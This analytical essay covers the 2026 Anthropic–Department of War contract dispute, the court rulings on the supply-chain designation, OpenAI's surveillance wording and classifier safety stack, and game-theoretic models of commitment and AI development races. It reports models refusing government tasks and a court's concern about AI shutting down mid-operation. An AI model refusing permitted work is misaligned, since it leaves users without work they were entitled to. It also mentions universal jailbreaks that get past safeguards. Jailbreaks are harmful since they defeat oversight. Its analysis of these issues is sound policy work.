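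One reason to permit the use of secret intercepts but not of records that anyone can buy is that the surveillance act comes with a special court and legal limits, whereas, as Amodei pointed out, the government can buy detailed commercial records without a warrant. He argued that AI can combine this scattered data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, and that the law hasn't caught up. If Anthropic had given way on commercial data, its surveillance limit would have added little to existing law, but if the department had given way, a supplier would have been forbidding something that the law allowed. Most of the original dispute was therefore about the few remaining words, and it was hard to find a reading of them that let both sides claim to have kept their word.

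Michael asked to speak to Amodei and was told he was in a meeting. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced the designation on X, adding that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Altman announced OpenAI's agreement later that night.

On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei updated contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

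### Who should decide

The government argues that elected officials should have authority over lawful military uses of AI, and this argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are reasonable. If the department accepts one supplier's moral limits, it has no obvious reason to reject another's. The next supplier might refuse to help defend a particular ally, or object to nuclear deterrence. The armed forces' options would then depend on whose software they had installed, and voters could do nothing about it.

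Limits also need interpreting, sometimes during a war. Michael said in court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would take it to mean that he needed a company's permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic told the department that it had no objection to that use, and the district court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Even so, an officer planning the next operation could reasonably want to know in advance whether Anthropic would object.

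Anthropic argues that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The department could still use another supplier's system to build autonomous weapons or analyse Americans' data. Forcing a company to take part in something it considers undemocratic demands much more of it than asking it not to interfere. Lawful uses may also lack real democratic approval, because the law has not kept up with AI.

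The two red lines aren't equally strong. The red line on autonomous weapons was partly a claim about reliability, which Anthropic was in a good position to judge. Amodei didn't rule out such weapons forever, and said that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. The two sides could have agreed on reliability tests. The surveillance limit was a political judgement, on which a software company has no special expertise, so the argument that elected officials should decide is strongest there.

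In principle, the government can decide what the military does while suppliers decide what they sell. That division is harder to maintain when the government can't switch suppliers quickly. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Anthropic was the only AI company whose technology worked on the department's classified systems, and even in his angry post Trump allowed six months to replace it. During those months, a refusal by Anthropic would have worked a little like a veto. That is a decent argument for having several suppliers and a planned handover, which Anthropic had offered, but it does little to justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for its own payroll.

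### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco reviewed one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She blocked all three in March and ruled against the government on 27 August.

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't access a model once the department had installed it. The government backed away from Michael's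 claim and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

Department rules also required the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead. Nobody gave Anthropic a chance to answer the accusations first. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

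The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to pause the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

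Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focused on a more plausible risk than remote sabotage. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A refusal can disrupt a soldier's work whether or not the supplier intended it. But one of the refusals discussed in Lin's ruling involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, which suggests that testing and configuration could deal with at least some of this risk.

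| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
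| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The two rulings on the meaning of "supply chain risk" can both stand, because the second law is broader. It also lets the department delay notice when national security is urgent. The free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile, because the courts explained the same dispute differently. Lin relied heavily on the fact that the threat of a designation came only after the argument became public. The majority answered that the department had just declared the contract term essential and Anthropic had just refused it. Both explanations could be partly true, but Lin's better accounts for a government-wide ban that covered agencies with no part in any war.

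The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The wider bans are blocked, so other agencies can buy Claude and defence contractors can use it for unrelated work. That leaves Anthropic much better off than it would have been under Hegseth's post, but worse off than if the department had only ended the contract. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, called the appeals ruling troubling because it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

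Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how the law applied to Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. At that hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. But every large language model is unpredictable, so this reasoning depends heavily on distrust.

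On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to different kinds of threat.

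The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government said it would appeal Lin's ruling (The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

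Relations outside the courtroom have improved. In June the administration restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but lifted the restrictions a few weeks later after the two sides agreed on guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

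### Did they just dislike each other?

Frenkel and colleagues blame the collapse on weeks of frustration between men who had different philosophies of AI and didn't like one another. There is good evidence of dislike. Michael publicly called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex" the night before the deadline, and Amodei and Altman were old rivals. The reporters' sources said Michael preferred dealing with Altman.

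But hostility is a weak explanation for why there was no deal by Friday. The district court described the private negotiations as consistently respectful, and Michael still thought a deal was very close five days after the public insults. OpenAI also accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, so the department had a reason to prefer OpenAI's offer whether or not it liked Altman.

Bargaining theory explains this dispute better. Both sides had made public commitments that left them little room to compromise. If the department gave way, other AI companies would learn that it could be made to do so, and Anthropic had to worry about what its staff and customers would conclude from a concession. The OpenAI deal let the department leave the negotiations instead of giving in, as in Compte and Jehiel's model. Anthropic's willingness to risk billions of dollars over a $200 million contract is also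 roughly what Ginges and colleagues would predict for a sacred value, though a company might do the same to protect its reputation.

This explanation works almost too easily, because the same theory could have explained an agreement between Anthropic and the department at 4:55 p.m. as a result of the deadline. The theory is more useful where its prediction turned out to be wrong. It predicts that a party using a threat to get a deal will hold back the punishment until the deadline passes and make clear that agreement will prevent it. Trump announced the ban while the two sides were still talking. Lin also noted that, under the government's later argument about secretly corrupted models, accepting the terms on Friday would not have prevented the designation.

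Punishing Anthropic early makes more sense if the government mainly meant to warn other suppliers. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of the company, and that it might well have quietly signed a deal afterwards. Making an example of Anthropic would be a rational way to build a reputation for stubbornness, but a government acting in anger would look much the same from outside. Anger or politics probably explains the tone and breadth of the punishment better than any bargaining model, and may explain why nobody allowed another hour to settle a few words.

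The emails of 4 March are the best evidence that the commitments and the deadline mattered more than the two men's dislike of each other. They had more reason than ever for resentment, yet they were still exchanging drafts after the deadline had passed, though they never signed one. Also on 4 March, Anthropic received the formal designation, and a news site published an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the safety terms of OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying. Either the designation or the memo may have ended the talks.

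## Making a concession hold

Even if Anthropic and the Department of War had agreed on those last few words, each would have had to trust the other to stick to them. A concession is worth much less if the party that made it can take it back. Once Claude was running on the department's classified systems, the department could have interpreted the surveillance limit more loosely. Anthropic could have trained the next version of Claude to refuse more requests.

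### Why a good deal can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some peaceful split would leave both better off. One reason is that states have incentives to misrepresent their strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem, which could also stop Aruna from selling her house to a buyer who might demolish it.

Suppose two states share 100 points a year. The stronger one has an 80% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything from then on, and the damage would reduce each side's total by 10 points a year. Fighting is therefore worth 70 points a year to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one, so both would prefer a permanent 75–25 split to war. But the weaker state is growing, and by next year it would have an even chance of winning. War would then be worth only 40 points a year to its rival, so the growing state could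 push the rival's share down to about 40.

Over ten years, the stronger state expects 700 points if it fights now but gets about 460 if it waits, even if the weaker state hands over all 100 points in the first year. The weaker state would promise to keep to a 75–25 split, because that would give it 250 points over the decade instead of 100. But nobody can enforce that promise once the weaker state becomes the stronger one, so they fight.

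A software contract can fail in the same way. Suppose a deal would give a developer 40 points and a ministry 60, compared with 20 and 40 without one, and the ministry promises not to use the system for surveillance. After installing it, the ministry could gain another 15 points by breaking the promise. The developer would lose 25, leaving it with 15, which is less than it would have had without a deal. If the developer expects this, it won't sign, and each side misses out on 20 points.

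The ministry will keep its promise if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than the 15 points it could gain by breaking it. If the penalty is 50 points, the developer needs more than a 30% chance of catching a breach. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed 150 points, which is more than the whole deal is worth.

Inspection raises the chance of catching a breach, and precise wording makes it harder to deny one. Termination rights, courts and reputation provide the penalties. Control over the product can do more than any of these, because a developer that can block a use doesn't have to catch or punish anyone. But the ministry has a commitment problem too, because once it has rebuilt its work around the system, a developer with that much control could demand more money or block something the ministry needs.

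Fearon also considered disputes over things that the parties can't divide, which seems to describe a red line. Powell (2006) argued that these are also commitment problems. Two parties who can't split a ban on surveillance could toss a coin for it, and both might prefer that to a damaging fight, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

### All lawful purposes

OpenAI announced its deal with the Department of War a few hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company published only a few paragraphs of the contract.

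The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. The more specific limits mostly refer to existing rules. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of them requires human control in a particular case, this limit doesn't forbid the system from directing the weapons independently.

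Anthropic had wanted two exceptions that would apply even to lawful uses. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who studies government procurement law, writes that the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted the power to enforce its own prohibitions, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the department interprets first. Tillipman thinks the department accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling a system during an operation.

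A government can reasonably want that, and the supplier still gets written legal limits and some technical safeguards. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, called the same arrangement the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Altman's explanation, in Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), was that Anthropic may have wanted more operational control than OpenAI did.

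Repeating the law in a contract gives the company a right to complain, although only about things that were already illegal. OpenAI generally couldn't go to court to defend other people's Fourth Amendment rights, which protect them from unreasonable searches. It could, however, claim that the department had broken its own agreement, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains.

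### The surveillance wording

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". The Transformer article *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objected that almost any constraint would make monitoring "constrained" and that data for sale might not count as private. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the department, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and didn't think it needed a warrant.

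OpenAI's first replies were poor. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the agreement didn't permit analyzing bulk data on Americans, but couldn't point to a clause that prevented it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrongly said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such analysis. Mulligan later conceded that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying data, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

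Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording for its Pentagon deal. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to the change but had not yet formally signed it.

| | Original wording | Addition of 2 March |
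|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Domestic surveillance", including deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Which data it mentions | "Private information" | Personal or identifiable information, including data bought commercially |
| Does intent matter? | Not mentioned | Yes: "intentionally" and "deliberate" |

Anthropic's talks with the department had broken down over purchased data three days earlier. Either the department gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, or it thought the new wording would restrict it very little.

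The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the second explanation plausible. An analyst tracing a foreign arms dealer might ask the system to search purchased location data for every phone that has been near the dealer's hotels, and the results might include 300 Americans. The analyst deliberately ran the search, but the department could argue that the target was foreign and that nobody intentionally put those Americans under surveillance.

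The US government has made this kind of argument before. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that for years the government described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental to collecting foreign communications. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) describes a 2013 Senate hearing at which the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, denied that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. When a senator pressed him, he added "Not wittingly". Documents leaked a few months later contradicted him.

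The published wording doesn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring" either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the department would call it surveillance if it used OpenAI's model to compile dossiers on citizens from existing databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't a neutral critic, but the contract's drafters could have answered his objection by defining the terms.

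Tillipman suggests that the contract could either define domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental results or set procedures for handling them. In the arms dealer example, such procedures might require the system to hide the 300 names until an independent official approved their release. Tillipman warns that without a change like this, the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition.

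The addition is still better than the original. Buying location data to follow particular American protesters would be very hard to reconcile with it. It is much less clear whether the addition covers a broad search with a foreign purpose, and most disputes would probably be about such searches.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This would be a substantial limit, but the contract language OpenAI published doesn't include it. Carson didn't believe the provision existed, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Mulligan told one critic that OpenAI had no obligation to share the contract's language.

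### What happens if the law changes

A limit that refers to the law could loosen if the government relaxes the law. OpenAI says its systems would still have to meet the current surveillance and weapons standards, because the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today".

The published text gives this claim limited support. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. If the department dropped a requirement for human control in 2027, OpenAI's limit would survive provided another part of the contract fixes the rules as they stood in 2026. Otherwise, the limit could disappear without any change to the contract.

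OpenAI's national security lead said the company intended "all lawful use" to mean lawful when the parties signed. That reading matters most for the rules the department writes itself. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that the department can change many of them whenever it likes. A court would consider the contract's text and the department's intent as well as OpenAI's.

Specifying the law as of a particular date wouldn't stop the government from reinterpreting it. Government lawyers could later decide that a 1978 law permits something they had thought it prohibited. Tillipman notes that the parties agree about what the law requires only until the government changes its interpretation.

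### Keeping the model in OpenAI's hands

OpenAI's best argument is that it backs up the wording with technical controls. It provides the model only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It also runs its own safeguards around the model, called a "safety stack", including classifiers that flag or block certain requests. Anthropic had no such control over Claude.

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That makes sense for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle take instructions from a data centre. Cloud-only deployment also does little to prevent surveillance, because analysts can search location records from an office.

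For surveillance, the classifiers matter more because they could stop a prohibited request before it does any harm, which a court can rarely do. But a classifier may have only a table of phone locations and a request to sort it, with nothing to show whose phones they are, where the data came from or why the analyst wants it. Users can also find ways around safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Transformer, reported finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a system's safeguards on many kinds of request, for every system it tested.

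The contract may also limit what the classifiers can block. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the department is allowed all lawful uses. The published text doesn't specify which prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request. In his January strategy memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

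The department has good reason to ask whether OpenAI can update its classifiers on its own, because an update could block a task that soldiers relied on the day before. The appeals court later described a similar danger when it upheld Anthropic's designation. Control over the classifiers protects OpenAI if the department breaks its promise, but it also means the department has to rely on OpenAI to use that control with restraint.

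Altman's comments to staff suggest OpenAI doesn't expect to win many of these arguments. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. So OpenAI's control over its safeguards may last only as long as the department thinks its models are worth the trouble.

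OpenAI also relies on its own employees with security clearances. Its engineers help the department use the system, and its safety researchers are supposed to be "in the loop". These employees might notice a suspicious project that a classifier would miss. But Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) points out that the department has more than two million service members and that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Cleared employees who found a violation could raise it internally but generally couldn't tell the public.

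### What OpenAI could do about a violation

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke it. Termination would stop future misuse but couldn't undo a search the department had already run. OpenAI would also lose a customer that had just tried to blacklist another supplier. The department might reasonably doubt OpenAI would terminate, especially in a dispute over an ambiguous word like "intentionally".

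Termination rights can also be weaker than they look. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to the AI companies were "other transactions", agreements outside the usual procurement rules in which the parties must write their own terms for disputes and termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

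Courts could make the department pay, but probably months or years after the violation. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and might never find out about the violation. Their constitutional rights don't depend on OpenAI, but a secret programme is hard to challenge on those grounds too.

Reputational pressure has worked best so far. Employees and customers got the surveillance wording changed within days, much faster than a lawsuit could have. But they could object only to the parts of the contract they could read. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Department of Justice, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter. Some secrecy about military systems is justified, but it is hard to see how publishing a general definition of "domestic surveillance" would help an enemy.

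### The request for fewer refusals

In September 2026, a freedom of information lawsuit revealed more about what the department had wanted. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one document described "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". Training a model to refuse very little could weaken OpenAI's main safeguard even if the company's red lines stayed the same.

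The document was labelled as version P00003 of the contract. Both sides had signed a separate paper, dated 6 February, agreeing to an expanded version with that number. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer initially confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

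OpenAI said that it had rejected the language, that the department had agreed to remove it, and that the company had never signed a contract containing it. The department said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower, because it would still be true if an earlier version had contained the phrase and then been replaced.

The documents are good evidence that the department asked for a model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI's own account confirms it, but they don't prove that OpenAI agreed. The signature and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did. Two consistent denials contradict this, though both come from parties with an interest in the answer. The 27 February contract has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted the section's entire text.

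The request fits what the department was getting elsewhere. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported in February that Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the same term for the unclassified platform GenAI.mil but kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails.

The 27 February contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands and has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found no such section in the papers released on Google and xAI. This doesn't show that OpenAI negotiated better oversight than Google or xAI, because the government had not yet released those two companies' contracts for classified networks.

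### Standard terms for every supplier

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, has tried to set common terms for AI suppliers. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. It would have extended the "any lawful" purpose standard to civilian agencies and prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

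Companies objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describe the main changes.

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems in general | Large language models that process government data |
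| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower |
| Foreign components | Prohibited, including open-source data and research | Restricted less strictly |
| Supplier's costs when a system is retired | No cap | Capped |
| Ending a contract for a supplier's breach | No special warning | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| Trade secrets | No exemption from documentation duties | Exempt |
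| "Unbiased AI" duty | Included | Stricter |

Most of these changes were concessions to suppliers. The notice requirement also helps with the commitment problem, because it gives a supplier time to correct a mistake before losing the contract. But GSA made the political neutrality requirement stricter, and companies complained that they couldn't tell how to meet it. In Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), one industry executive called the language "very mushy" and objected that GSA would test models against benchmarks it hadn't disclosed. The vague language favours the government too, since GSA would decide whether a supplier had kept its promise.

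Suppliers also objected to being held responsible for systems they don't control. The June draft would have applied to the whole supply chain, including companies that have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Nvidia was worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Their publishers may never see government data or deal with the government, so they couldn't accept duties to protect that data, and Nvidia thought this would exclude their models from federal contracts.

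Palantir had the opposite worry, that a company offering other firms' models on its platform would be responsible for everything those models did. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued the agency had no authority to impose such a rule across government. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, said many contractors couldn't guarantee a model's neutrality or stop the developer's staff from reviewing content. Holding contractors to promises they can't keep doesn't make those promises more reliable, so a better clause would give each duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the system.

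GSA issued the clause at the start of October without waiting for a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and included some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

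The public could read and comment on GSA's drafts before the clause took effect, whereas OpenAI's critics had to work from excerpts and social media posts after the company had made its deal. Standard terms also give every supplier the same baseline, so a company that accepts a safeguard doesn't have to worry that a rival will win the contract by refusing it. OpenAI seems to have wanted something similar when it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

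Negotiated terms can fit a particular system much better than a standard clause can. Cloud-only deployment may be a sensible safeguard for a chatbot on a classified network, but it would rule out a translation model that soldiers need where there is no connection. GSA's trouble with open-weight models and platforms comes from trying to cover very different products with one clause.

Standard terms also bind suppliers more tightly than they bind the government. GSA officials can exempt a company from a change to its existing contract, but they often refuse, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). A company that won't accept the change may lose its contract extension, and GSA has previously threatened to cut such companies off from new orders. GSA can also revise the clause and ask every supplier to accept the new version, so the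 clause may not give a supplier a lasting promise from the government, such as a ban on analysing Americans' bulk data.

Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should provide the answer for that kind of promise. A law would apply to every supplier, and an official couldn't remove it by amending a contract. But Congress could write the law vaguely or repeal it, and passing one takes much longer than the three days OpenAI needed to change its surveillance wording. Until Congress acts, a negotiated contract with technical controls is probably the best protection a supplier can get, but it would be more convincing if outsiders could read the terms.

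## Why rival developers hesitate to concede first

Even developers that would all prefer stricter limits on deployment may wait for each other to go first, because the first to act could lose business to a less careful rival. Standard contract terms protect careful suppliers from this risk, but most limits on deployment come with no such protection.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers could each accept a burdensome limit, such as three months of safety testing before every release. If both accept it, they get 3 points each. If neither does, they rush out worse products and get 1 each. If only one accepts, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

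| | Rival accepts the limit | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer refuses | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The developer's points come first.)

Refusing earns the developer one more point whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival accepts the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival refuses. The rival reasons the same way, so both refuse and get 1 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and promising to accept the limit doesn't change the outcome if a developer loses nothing by breaking the promise.

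A penalty of 2 points for refusing reverses the result. A developer that refuses then gets 2 points if its rival accepts and minus 1 if its rival also refuses, so accepting is better in both cases. Neither developer has to trust the other, but the penalty works only if someone catches more than half of refusals.

If there is no penalty but a developer that refuses alone gets only 2 points instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid the less tested product, each developer would accept if it were sure that the other would. A developer that thinks the other will accept with probability p expects 3p points from accepting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from refusing. Accepting is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. This version is a Stag Hunt, and the developers can solve the problem by talking to each other.

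### What makes restraint easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield used a general form of this game to ask when AI companies would keep investing in safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They note that drug companies also gain from being first but don't usually race to sell untested pills. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make safety failures expensive. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

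"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the other is to cooperate, and the other four are the payoffs in the table. In the second version of the game, raising the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 4 lowers the trust each developer needs to cooperate from 50% to about 33%. So does raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, cutting the payoff for refusing alone from 2 to 1, or cutting the payoff when both refuse from 1 to 0.5. A government could therefore help by giving contracts to developers that test their systems, even without fining those that don't.

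Self-regulation can change the payoffs too, but its record in other industries is mixed. Askell and colleagues compare the body that inspects American nuclear plants with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. People generally consider the nuclear body more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

The model simplifies a lot. Companies can invest a bit more or less in safety, and they may disagree in good faith about whether someone has broken an agreement. They also meet repeatedly, so treating their choice as a one-off game is too pessimistic. Being first may not be worth much if later entrants can copy the leader cheaply.

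Regulators also have to be careful about which agreements between rivals they encourage. A price war is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the companies in it, but their customers are better off if the companies don't agree to keep prices high.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

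A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At enmity 0, a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and at enmity 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2, neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both start at full safety. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the team gains nothing by lowering its safety level.

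The result changes if the teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can see how close its rival is, and it lowers its own safety until the rival would have to take too big a risk to overtake it. At enmity 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

The paper's formulas give these overall risks of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

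| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the safest case is always the one where teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Sharing information about capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own, but only when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill.

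The percentages should not be taken literally, because the model assumes a single winner and a single finish line, while Askell and colleagues think AI could be a race that never ends. Still, developers publish benchmark scores for each new AI model, so the industry is probably closer to the right-hand column than the left.

The result need not conflict with the case for transparency, because the two concern different information. Rivals have reason to trust a developer that shows them what safety tests it runs, but they also have reason to hurry if they learn how close it is to a breakthrough. Some disclosures give them both reasons. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was useful to legislators, but every rival could also learn from it how fast they would have to go to keep up.

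### Small steps, announced in advance

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to begin disarming without a treaty. One side would announce a small concession, invite the other to make one too, and carry out its own on schedule even if the other side had promised nothing. It would always keep enough weapons to defend itself. If the other side responded in kind, the next concession could be bigger.

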